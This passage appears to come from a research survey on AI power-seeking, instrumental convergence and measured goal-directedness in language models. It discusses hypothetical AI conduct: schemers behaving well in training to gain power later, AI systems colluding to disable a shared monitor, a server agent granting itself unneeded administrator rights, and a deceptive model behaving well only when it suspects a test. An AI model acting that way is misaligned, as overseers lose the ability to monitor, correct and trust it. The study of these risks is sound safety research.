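| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, and one that is hard to please prefers the boost. We can't say which power agents will tend to seek without knowing which kind is more common.

The problem disappears if an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position is better for any goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting it than about agents surrounded by rivals of similar strength, for whom seeking power is risky.

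The more satisfied an agent already is, the less risk it will accept. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 0.99 to an agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If the agent expects 0.5 without seeking power, it should seek power if its chance of success is above about 51%. If it expects 0.95, it needs a chance above about 96%. Modest goals therefore restrain an agent strongly when success is uncertain, but hardly at all when success is almost guaranteed.

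Tarsney also considers agents that are intrinsically averse to seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power, so agents might still seek power more often than not. Thorstad would reject the assumption of ignorance, because he expects training to make some values much more likely than others.

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends orders a pizza, and each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to each other.

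### Where partial goal-directedness enters

Carlsmith groups his conditions for dangerous power-seeking under agency, motivation and incentives. Different kinds of partial goal-directedness can prevent an agent from meeting different conditions.

| Group | Condition | How an agent can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning produces its behaviour | It acts from habit or imitation |
| Agency | It carries out its plans | It lapses or chooses noisily |
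| Agency | It considers plans for gaining power | Its default policy rarely suggests them |
| Motivation | It cares about outcomes | It values only the actions themselves |
| Motivation | It cares for long enough | Its goal is brief or easily lost |
| Incentives | Seeking power looks best overall | Its other goals make power too costly |

Unlike an agent with the other shortcomings, an agent with competing goals can still choose every action for its expected outcomes. Better planning would not remove the agent's scruples, but it might help the agent find a route to power that those scruples allow.

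Carlsmith separates the incentives using the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has to weigh how much she likes her present life, wants the money, dislikes lying and stealing, and fears getting caught. She thinks she has a 50% chance of success.

Suppose her present life is worth 60 to her and the money, with a life on the run, is worth 100. The lying and stealing subtract 30 if she succeeds, and failure is worth −20 overall. With a 50% chance of success, trying is worth 0.5 × (100 − 30) + 0.5 × (−20) = 25, which is less than 60, so she stays honest. Now suppose she finds a way that is certain to work and troubles her conscience much less, subtracting only 5. Stealing is then worth 95, so she does it, although her values have not changed.

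According to Carlsmith, classic arguments about AI takeover often assume a system that could take over the world with almost no risk and by many different routes. Such a system could ignore how bad failure would be and could probably find a route compatible with its scruples, so it would need only a slight preference for having taken over. Thorstad's argument from competing values is therefore weaker for systems with many safe routes to power than for systems with few, risky ones.

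### When weak goals add up

Several weak goals can give an agent a strong interest in power if the same power serves all of them and the agent considers them together. Suppose a language model that manages a company's servers has 20 projects. Administrator rights would add 1 unit of value to each project, but getting them would mean giving up 10 units. The rights aren't worth getting for any single project, but they are for all 20 together, because the total gain is twice the loss. If the model considers only one project at a time, it never has enough reason to take the rights.

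Short-term goals can add up over time in the same way. Suppose a system gets a reward of 1 per step, and 10 steps of preparation would triple that for every later step. A single 15-step project does not justify the preparation. But if the system's goal covers 20 such projects in a row and it keeps its power between them, it collects 870 by preparing first and 300 otherwise. Giving a system short tasks therefore offers much less protection if its goal also covers the tasks that come after.

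Objections also add up. If taking the rights would also break a rule weighted at 15, their total rises to 25, more than the combined benefit of 20.

Two goals can conflict over how to use power and still both give an agent reason to get it. The conflict weakens this shared reason when it makes the power less useful for each goal. Suppose the office robot has one goal of fetching coffee and another of fetching tea, but can fetch only one drink. Under each goal, its own drink is worth 1, the other drink 0, and staying in the corridor 0.6. Either goal alone would give the robot reason to enter the kitchen. But if the robot will toss a coin to decide which drink to fetch, entering is worth only 0.5 under each goal, so both goals give it reason to stay in the corridor.

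The same question arises when the goals belong to separate AI systems. Carlsmith notes that systems need both the ability and a motive to coordinate. Copies of one model might share a goal, but they could be rivals if each wanted power for itself. Systems with different goals might make a deal, but only if each expected to benefit. They would probably agree more easily to disable a monitor that watches them all than to split money or computing power, because disabling the monitor would benefit every system and leave nothing to divide.

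## Whether capable systems stay only partly goal-directed

Partial goal-directedness can reduce the danger only while it lasts. According to the coherence argument, it won't last, because an agent with inconsistent preferences keeps losing things it values until training, its users or the agent itself removes the inconsistency. According to the argument from success, partial goal-directedness makes no difference once a system can do very hard things, because most plans that achieve such things involve gaining power. Both arguments depend on assumptions about how AI systems choose their actions, and commercial demand for autonomous agents may push systems toward full goal-directedness more strongly than anything either argument describes.

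### Paying to go round in circles

Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea, tea to water and water to coffee, and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one it prefers. It starts with water, pays for tea, pays again for coffee, and pays a third time for water. It now has the drink it started with and three pence less.

Coherence arguments generalise from cases like this. The best known uses a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between gambles. If an agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences never run in circles and meet two further conditions, it chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. An advanced system would presumably not keep losing things for nothing, so it should come to behave like a maximiser, the kind of agent for which the case for instrumental convergence is clearest.

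Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways that pressure toward goal-directedness could work. An agent might make its own preferences more consistent, its designers or training might do so, or consistent agents might outcompete inconsistent ones.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the mathematics alone does not imply goal-directed behaviour. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and define

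U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the agent would in fact do after h, and 0 otherwise.

Every agent maximises some utility function of this kind, including a robot that twitches on the floor and the chess machine that plays from a book. The agent that swaps drinks might simply enjoy swapping. Grace compares it to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not cheated that traveller. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

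The theorem therefore describes how an agent with goals can pursue them consistently. It does not show that an intelligent system must have goals about outcomes, because a system made entirely of habits could also satisfy the theorem.

Grace accepts this logic but thinks it misses the point, because an argument can show that goal-directed behaviour is more likely without showing that anything else is impossible. She adds that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences, not on the preferences an observer could invent for it. For example, suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars, one enjoying a rest and the other arguing over whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the arguing couple has a conflict to resolve, and they will probably drive off once they have resolved it.

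Her other example is a software assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $1 more than it did at first and can't attend the classes it upgraded for. If it wants a good membership and low costs, but weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

Grace expects such changes to leave an agent with much the same concerns and fewer conflicts between them. Suppose an agent values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones. It might buy at fifteen and sell at ten, losing five blue balls each time. It is more likely to settle on a value of twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of trades. It would then waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively.

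### Where the pressure might stop

Grace does not know how strong this pressure is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, although she notes that designed machines can quickly acquire abilities that took evolution far longer. She also says that the pressure depends on how much effort reform takes. An agent has little reason to spend 100 units of effort to remove an inconsistency that loses it one unit a year. It may also find an easier remedy, such as refusing to buy back a drink it has already paid to give up.

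Coherence would also remove only some kinds of partial goal-directedness. It would reduce wasteful noise and give an agent with conflicting goals a stable way to trade them off, and so the single reward function that the counting theorems require. But a perfectly coherent agent could still care only about the next ten minutes, or refuse to rob banks because it values honesty.

Pressure from users may even make an agent less inclined to seek power. In another of Grace's examples, an owner would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but the owner's AI system buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The system may be perfectly consistent by its own standards, but the owner still has a reason to change it, because the owner wants it to be consistent with the owner's preferences, which may include staying in charge.

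### From satisficer to maximiser

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that a satisficer may not remain one. A satisficer seems safer than a maximiser because it settles for a good enough result instead of aiming for the best. Armstrong's satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a target. If it values each paperclip at 1 and has a target of 9, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

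A maximiser with the same utility function as a satisficer would always expect to do at least as well as the satisficer, because it never passes over a better option. So if some plan meets the satisficer's target, the satisficer can also meet it by turning itself into a maximiser that carries out the plan. If the plan is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be the easier way to reach the target.

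This shows that the satisficer would accept the change, but not that it would prefer it. A commenter called BruceyB gave an example where the satisficer has to change. On a game show, it tosses a coin and gets eight paperclips if it loses. If it wins, it can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. A satisficer with a target of nine would take the nine, so before the toss it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would refuse the nine to get ten, so it expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9. The satisficer can therefore meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser or by committing to a whole strategy in advance, which would make it act like a maximiser without any rewriting.

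Armstrong's argument assumes that the agent can easily rewrite itself or build a successor, that other agents don't penalise it for being a maximiser, and that its utility keeps rising beyond the target. If a tenth paperclip were worth nothing to the agent, it would have no reason to prefer the maximiser's strategy on the game show. An agent with capped utility can still cause trouble, because it may keep counting its nine paperclips to check that they are all there.

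A satisficer that is indifferent to becoming a maximiser may still become one eventually, because a maximiser has little reason to change back. Suppose the satisficer picks at random among acceptable plans, and one in a hundred of them turns it into a maximiser. If its choices are independent, it has a 63% chance of becoming a maximiser within 100 choices.

Armstrong later described a design that avoids the direct route in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017). The agent tries to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper bound, and becoming a maximiser might push it above the upper bound. He says the design isn't directly useful. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* similarly describes agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target.

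### The argument from success

Rob Bensinger makes a different argument in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He considers a plan drawn at random, with shorter plans more likely, from all written plans that would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a brain on a computer). He thinks that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, and that the danger comes from the task rather than the kind of mind that produced the plan. If he is right, a system that arrived at such a plan by imitation or luck would be as dangerous as one that reached it by planning.

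Turner replied in 2026 that Bensinger's claim is about most successful plans for a single goal, so it differs from instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals. Turner argues that both claims need assumptions about AI psychology, by which he means anything that affects how a system chooses what to do. The world determines which plans would work, but not which of them a system will think of or accept.

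Suppose 1,000 plans would achieve some goal and 990 of them involve seizing power. A system that picks one at random seizes power 99% of the time. If it is a thousand times as likely to generate any given safe plan as any given dangerous one, it seizes power about 9% of the time. If it recognises and rejects every dangerous plan, it never seizes power.

Turner says that the world does determine the "alignment tax", which is how much a system lowers its chance of success by staying safe. If the best plan has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has 85%, the tax is five percentage points. Whether the system settles for the lower chance depends on its psychology. Turner accepts that if no safe plan could succeed, the danger would come from attempting the task itself.

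One reply to Turner compares plans with gas molecules. When someone closes a door between two equal containers of gas, about half the molecules end up on each side. A person could in principle trap 55% of them on one side by moving the door with extraordinary precision, but the number of possible arrangements still explains why nobody does. The more an AI system's search for plans resembles closing the door without looking, the better the number of dangerous plans explains which kind it finds.

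Systems that learned from human text start with human-like plans rather than searching blindly. But as with the server model trained on success alone, this protects less against power-seeking as ordinary methods become less likely to succeed. Bensinger's argument is therefore most convincing for tasks where ordinary methods almost always fail and seizing power works.

### Imitation or search

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) that a system that could run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences could not be choosing its actions at random. He thinks it must either search for actions that bring about outcomes it wants or imitate skilled people. Imitation brings human restraint with it, but he thinks it cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. He therefore expects superintelligence to rely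 on search, and to be ruthless unless its designers discover how to prevent that.

Byrnes attributes the abilities of today's language models almost entirely to imitation. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so either imitation can achieve more than he expected or training on results contributes more. But proving a theorem doesn't require control over other people, so these successes are weak evidence about tasks that are hard because someone lacks resources or other people resist.

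In the comments, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build up science as humans did, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks the only method that would work for that long is judging ideas by their results, and that this would gradually replace what the models had learned from people. A commenter replies that humans in the same simulated world would make progress without becoming ruthless, so models that could imitate how people learn might do so too. Byrnes agrees that evolution gave humans social instincts that restrain them, but says nobody knows how to give an AI system an equivalent.

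### Clean and messy goals

The arguments so far tend to treat an agent's goal as separate from its ability to achieve goals. Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, calls agents with this separation clean. If a clean agent's goal changed, it would apply the same general ability to the new one. A messy agent acts on a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations trigger, so its goals, beliefs and skills are hard to tell apart.

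Carlsmith puts humans somewhere in between, since they can plan a task they have never done before but also take a biscuit from the jar without deciding to. He expects AI systems with roughly human ability, or even somewhat more, to stay somewhat messy. Explicit planning helps with varied tasks, but good habits are faster within a familiar range. A bond trader with the right instincts will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, although those instincts might fail with cryptocurrency.

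Messiness does not rule out power-seeking, as humans show. But it may make it harder for a model to scheme, which means behaving well in training only to gain power later. A schemer behaves well because it calculates that this will serve its goals, and it must be ready to stop when the calculation changes. Carlsmith compares two factory-farm workers, an animal-rights advocate who wants to earn money for charity and someone who loves the work. The advocate will probably do the job worse, because compassion interferes. If a messy schemer also performed worse at its training tasks, training would tend to select against it.

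### Whether intelligence brings coherence

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, roughly the opposite of what the coherence argument predicts. He asked some scientists to rank AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence. Entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

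These rankings are opinions, and they may partly reflect how hard it is to see what a clever agent is trying to do. An ant, by contrast, may look coherent because it does few things. Researchers began to test the conjecture on language models in 2026. If the conjecture is right, the failures of very capable systems may look more like industrial accidents than takeovers, though even an erratic agent can keep an advantage that takes only one step to gain.

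Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also doubts that AI systems will pursue one goal single-mindedly. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls such single-mindedness a hidden assumption of the argument that AI will inevitably seek power. He says models acquire many human-like personas from the text they first learn from, and that further training mostly selects among these personas instead of creating a new goal. He adds that further training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model does not have to work out for itself every means of reaching the goal.

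Amodei still takes the danger seriously, because models develop many strange behaviours and he expects some of them to be both destructive and persistent. He also thinks coherence increases with capability, because long tasks require it. A model might seek power because it has picked up a power-hungry personality, without reasoning that power would be useful for anything else. Such a model would not fit the classic argument, but it could be just as dangerous.

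Amodei and Sohl-Dickstein may be describing different kinds of coherence. A system can work steadily towards one result for ten hours and then pursue an incompatible one in its next task. Coherence within a task is enough to carry out a long plan, but schemes that depend on many separate runs rely more on coherence between tasks.

*On the Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to Amodei, objects that the single-minded agent is a carefully argued conclusion and not a hidden assumption. Even an agent with several goals may devote nearly everything to one of them if the others are easier to satisfy. Suppose an agent's utility is

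(1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − 1/(1 + y))

where x and y are the resources it spends on two goals. With a million units to divide, it does best by spending about 28 on the first goal and the rest on the second.

The example supports the critic's claim about how such an agent uses resources. But the first goal is almost completely satisfied, so the agent would not have sacrificed human welfare if that were the first goal. The calculation also assumes an agent that maximises a fixed sum, and Amodei disputes that AI systems work like that.

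### Demand for autonomous agents

Developers may build strongly goal-directed systems even if no theorem shows that capable systems must be that way. Byrnes describes a quadrillion-dollar market for AI that can create new industries and sciences as humans have. Customers will pay for a system that finishes a long job unattended and recovers from its mistakes, and that demand alone could lead developers to remove much of the noise and forgetfulness that now limit agents.

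Commercial pressure, unlike a logical force, depends on prices and laws. Suppose a firm earns 100 for each task an agent completes. A reckless agent completes 95% of tasks and a restrained one 90%, so the reckless agent earns 5 more per task on average. If the reckless agent causes damage of 100,000 once in 10,000 tasks, the expected damage is 10 per task. The firm will choose the reckless agent unless it has to pay for that damage.

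Customers can also want autonomy without wanting every part of full goal-directedness. For example, a customer may want an agent that plans well for a week but has no goals for what happens afterwards.

### Observations that would help decide

The table lists observations that would support each claim or count against it.

| Claim | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Agents remove their own inconsistencies | More capable systems make fewer inconsistent choices, even where training did not penalise them | Inconsistencies persist unless someone trains them away |
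| Satisficers become maximisers | Agents with modest targets build or become maximisers when they have the chance | They keep stopping at their targets over long runs |
| Success at ambitious tasks requires power | Systems with very different training all gain power when they succeed | Some succeed about as often without gaining power |
| Intelligence brings incoherence | Smarter systems are less consistent at equally demanding tasks | Their remaining errors all point the same way |
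| Models have personas, not a single goal | A model's aims change with its role | It pursues the same outcome in every role, by new routes if necessary |

Researchers could test whether commercial demand or a logical force makes systems more goal-directed by comparing systems of similar ability with different training. If systems trained only to answer questions began to pursue long-term aims of their own, that would suggest a pressure independent of commercial demand. Demand would be the better explanation if such aims appeared only in systems trained to act autonomously, and developers could then limit the aims by changing what they train for.

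## How goal-directed language model agents are

Language models pursue the goals people give them, but most tested models did so with less than their full ability, and many drifted from their goals over long tasks. Most of the evidence comes from models of 2024 and 2025, and limited evidence suggests that newer models keep to a goal better. In nearly all these tests, researchers assigned the goal, such as stacking blocks or running an investment fund. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a model could carry out a plan for gaining power than of whether it would form one.

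### Separating effort from ability

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability to do it, or may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count only the second kind of failure as a lack of goal-directedness. They tested each model's abilities on small subtasks, simulated how well it would do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compared this prediction with what it actually did:

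goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

Here "actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the average result of choosing at random, and "predicted" is the model's simulated result if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, each equally likely to be any height between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. If the model's measuring skill should get it to 17.2 cm but it only reaches 16.1 cm, it has gained 1.1 cm over random choice instead of the expected 2.2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring skill allows.

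Everitt and colleagues used four tasks with three to five simulated blocks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers of similar height | Listing arrangements, judging their heights, picking the best |
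| Plan and execute | Work out such a division and build it | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, then divide them and build the towers | All five |

In the plan-and-execute task, one action in five went wrong at random, and an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the model.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. They left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often invented the environment's replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on the two measuring tasks, although the gap was small enough to be chance. Most of the others clearly fell short on at least one task.

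The clearest shortfall was in measuring. Each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height, and the models could take any number of readings. Averaging four readings would have halved the error. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably take more readings, but went ahead without them and built poor towers.

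Information is useful for almost any goal, so taking another reading is a small example of pursuing a convergent means. These models understood why more readings would help but still took too few. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so losing track in a long text does not fully explain their failure.

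More capable models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was all they had to do, but no better than other models at the full plan-and-execute task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the full task, yet did about as well as their abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four tasks, which suggests that the score depends on the model and not just the task.

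Another test is close to a test of persistence, the third measure of convergence pressure. The models had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell down partway through, and they could then rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those with higher goal-directedness scores tended to rebuild more. On the information task, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell short of its predicted result.

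A low score doesn't explain why a model fails to use its full ability. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block 20 times. The model would then have competing goals rather than a weak one, and it might pursue the combination quite consistently. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If it put little effort into both, the prediction would be too low and the score too high.

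### Looking inside a model

A model can also fail while pursuing its goal because it misjudges its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such misjudgements by testing a model's behaviour and examining its internal activity. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, as it moved one square at a time through simulated mazes that it could see in full as text.

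The model's moves became less accurate as the mazes got harder. On 7 by 7 grids, 97% of its moves were on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 79% on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was evidently responding to the structure of the task rather than favouring a particular direction.

Other mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third maze, with two equally short routes, the model took the one with the useless key 67% of the time. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key.

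The network that Langosco and colleagues trained also collected useless keys, but it had learned to do so from reward. Arghal and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS-20B instead learned to associate keys with progress from text about games. In both cases, the agent pursued its goal imperfectly, which led it to seek keys, a usual means to success, more than the goal justified.

The researchers trained probes, which are small networks that predict a particular piece of information from the model's internal activity. A probe could identify what was in each square about 70% of the time. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it recovered the walls poorly. The model seems to have had a rough map, with the most detail about what mattered for its task.

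Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the best moves on this decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, a slightly wrong map would make some mistakes look right by chance, because two of the four possible moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal. The real maze predicted 87% of the model's moves, compared with 83% for the single most likely decoded map. Allowing several likely positions for the model and the goal raised the decoded map's figure above 87%, but this looser standard is also easier to meet.

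Researchers used other probes to look for plans. From the model's activity just before it began to reason, a probe could predict its next move 42% of the time. This rose to 66% with activity from just before it acted. Predicting five moves in a row was much harder. The best probe, which used the activity before reasoning, succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning seems to have made the next move easier to predict but the longer plan harder to detect.

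Reading a plan from a model's activity does not prove that the plan controls the model's moves. The researchers replaced the model's activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the model was somewhere else, but this changed its moves only when they did so in every layer at once. The evidence that plans cause behaviour is therefore weaker here than in the Sokoban network studied by Bush and colleagues, where changing the internal plan changed the moves to match.

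### Whose description of the goal?

Everitt and colleagues tested for a goal they had assigned. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, which Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024, can be applied to any goal an observer suggests. It measures how much better the observer can predict behaviour by assuming a noisy maximiser of that goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse in a maze has two ways on at each junction and takes the one towards some cheese 90% of the time. Assuming that it wants the cheese improves the observer's predictions by about 0.53 bits per junction, out of a possible 1. A mouse that turns at random scores 0.

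This is goal-directedness in the predictive sense, so the chess machine that plays from a book would score highly for the goal of giving checkmate.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the score depends on how the observer describes the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. All three descriptions predict the same turns in this maze, and an observer can always describe the goal in more detail. They also note that real agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese, predicting what one will do requires working out what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only measures how well an observer's model fits a system.

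Some researchers doubt that looking inside a system solves the problem, since different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. But this is a hard version of the problem, because the classifier was given only raw weights, while the probes in the maze study used a network's activity as it worked on a known task.

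The objection shows that a goal-directedness score means little without a stated goal. It matters less for instrumental convergence, because agents with slightly different goals often have reason to use the same means. A mouse that wants this cheese and one that wants any cheese both have reason to keep the passage open. Experiments can also rule out some descriptions of an agent's goal, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

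### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A model that gets something wrong may make the same mistake on every attempt or a different one each time. We would expect consistent mistakes from a system that competently pursues the wrong goal, while inconsistent ones look more like accidents. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this difference in *The Hot Mess of AI* to test the conjecture that greater intelligence makes systems less coherent.

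They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the target, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Suppose a robot should pour 100 ml of coffee. If it always pours 110 ml, its squared error is 100 and all of it is bias. If it pours 90 ml half the time and 110 ml the other half, its squared error is again 100, but all of it is variance. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

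error-incoherence = variance / error

For a set of questions, the researchers added up the variance over all of them and divided by the total error.

Multiple-choice answers have no natural scale like millilitres, so the researchers asked the models for the probability that each answer was right. They then used a version of the split based on KL divergence:

error = KL(y‖f̄) + average of KL(f̄‖f)

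Here y is the distribution with all the probability on the right answer, f is the model's answer on one attempt, and f̄ is a kind of average over all attempts. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

The experiments, run in the summer of 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions and repairs to real software. The researchers scored each repair by the tests it passed. The models also answered questions about their attitudes to matters such as self-preservation and changes to their goals.

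### Longer reasoning and larger models

In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. For example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was much less consistent but about as accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests an explanation that this check doesn't rule out. A short argument may be able to make only one or two of the possible answers look plausible, while a long one can support any of them. The result would then reflect the questions more than the models. The correlation still holds, but this possibility makes it less certain that long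 reasoning itself causes a model to lose direction.

Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think a larger reasoning budget may give a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes. The effect was much smaller than the difference between attempts that happened to be long and those that happened to be short.

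Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all kinds of questions. Their remaining errors were also more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

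RobertM, a user of the LessWrong forum, disputes the emphasis on size in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). He argues that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. For example, among Google's Gemma 3 models it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. He adds that the small imitating networks missed the target because they lacked ability, so their errors are weak evidence about whether a capable system would aim at something else.

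In replies to RobertM, Hägele and colleagues said that two of their three comparisons showed incoherence rising with intelligence. Those two were the network experiment and the earlier survey in which people ranked machines, animals and organisations, but for actual language models the relationship was mixed. In their summary of the work, they now call the relationship "inconsistent" and describe the link between incoherence and longer reasoning as their most robust finding.

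Averaging several attempts reliably reduced error-incoherence. The researchers combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini to each science question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If bias² is 0.02 and the variance of one answer is 0.08, variance makes up 80% of the error with one answer, 50% with four, and about 11% with 32. An agent that has already deleted a file can't average over several attempts, but it could compare several plans before acting. As with the robot at the switch, this removes occasional lapses but leaves whatever the model does consistently.

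### A share is not a rate

Error-incoherence says what a model's errors are like, not how many there are. The table uses invented figures.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 50% |
| B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 80% |

Model B has higher error-incoherence than model A but makes far fewer errors, both consistent and inconsistent. Models B and C have the same error-incoherence, although C has ten times as much consistent error. A rise in error-incoherence can therefore mean that a model has become more erratic, or just that its consistent errors have fallen faster than its inconsistent ones.

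The measure can also classify a rare but repeated act as incoherent. Suppose a model that manages servers does an ordinary repair in 99 runs out of 100, and in the other gives itself administrator rights it does not need. If we treat these as two possible answers and use squared differences between probabilities, its error is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 and its bias² is 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002. Variance then makes up 99% of the error, even though the model makes the same mistake each time it errs. If the rights are permanent, the model keeps them after a single such run.

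In a related objection, RobertM argues that a model that makes very few errors would count as extremely incoherent if it had a thousand times as much variance as bias, even though it might still pursue a harmful goal. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. Another commenter adds that good players often randomise on purpose, as in poker, and that a measure of consistency could wrongly count this as noise.

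The research team accepted part of the criticism. They agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for consistency between attempts, revised their blog post about the work, and conceded that some of their writing had overstated what the work implied for superintelligence. They still think a model with high variance and low bias is safer than the reverse, because its bad behaviour is less likely to add up over time or across copies. They also say a deceptive model would show up as bias, since it would keep bringing about the same unwanted result.

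That last reply holds only if the deceptive behaviour occurs during the test. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would make no consistent errors there, so the test would measure only its unintended mistakes. RobertM also points out that developers are working hard to build systems that pursue difficult aims over long periods. The research team answers that this work reduces consistent and inconsistent errors without favouring either, so the remaining errors could still be mostly inconsistent.

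David Johnston, commenting on RobertM's post, modestly defends the study. On one common picture of AI risk, a system becomes generally competent before its goal is right, and then errs by competently doing the wrong thing. Such errors should be consistent, so finding mostly inconsistent ones counts against that picture, though Johnston calls this extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems.

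### What lies behind the variance

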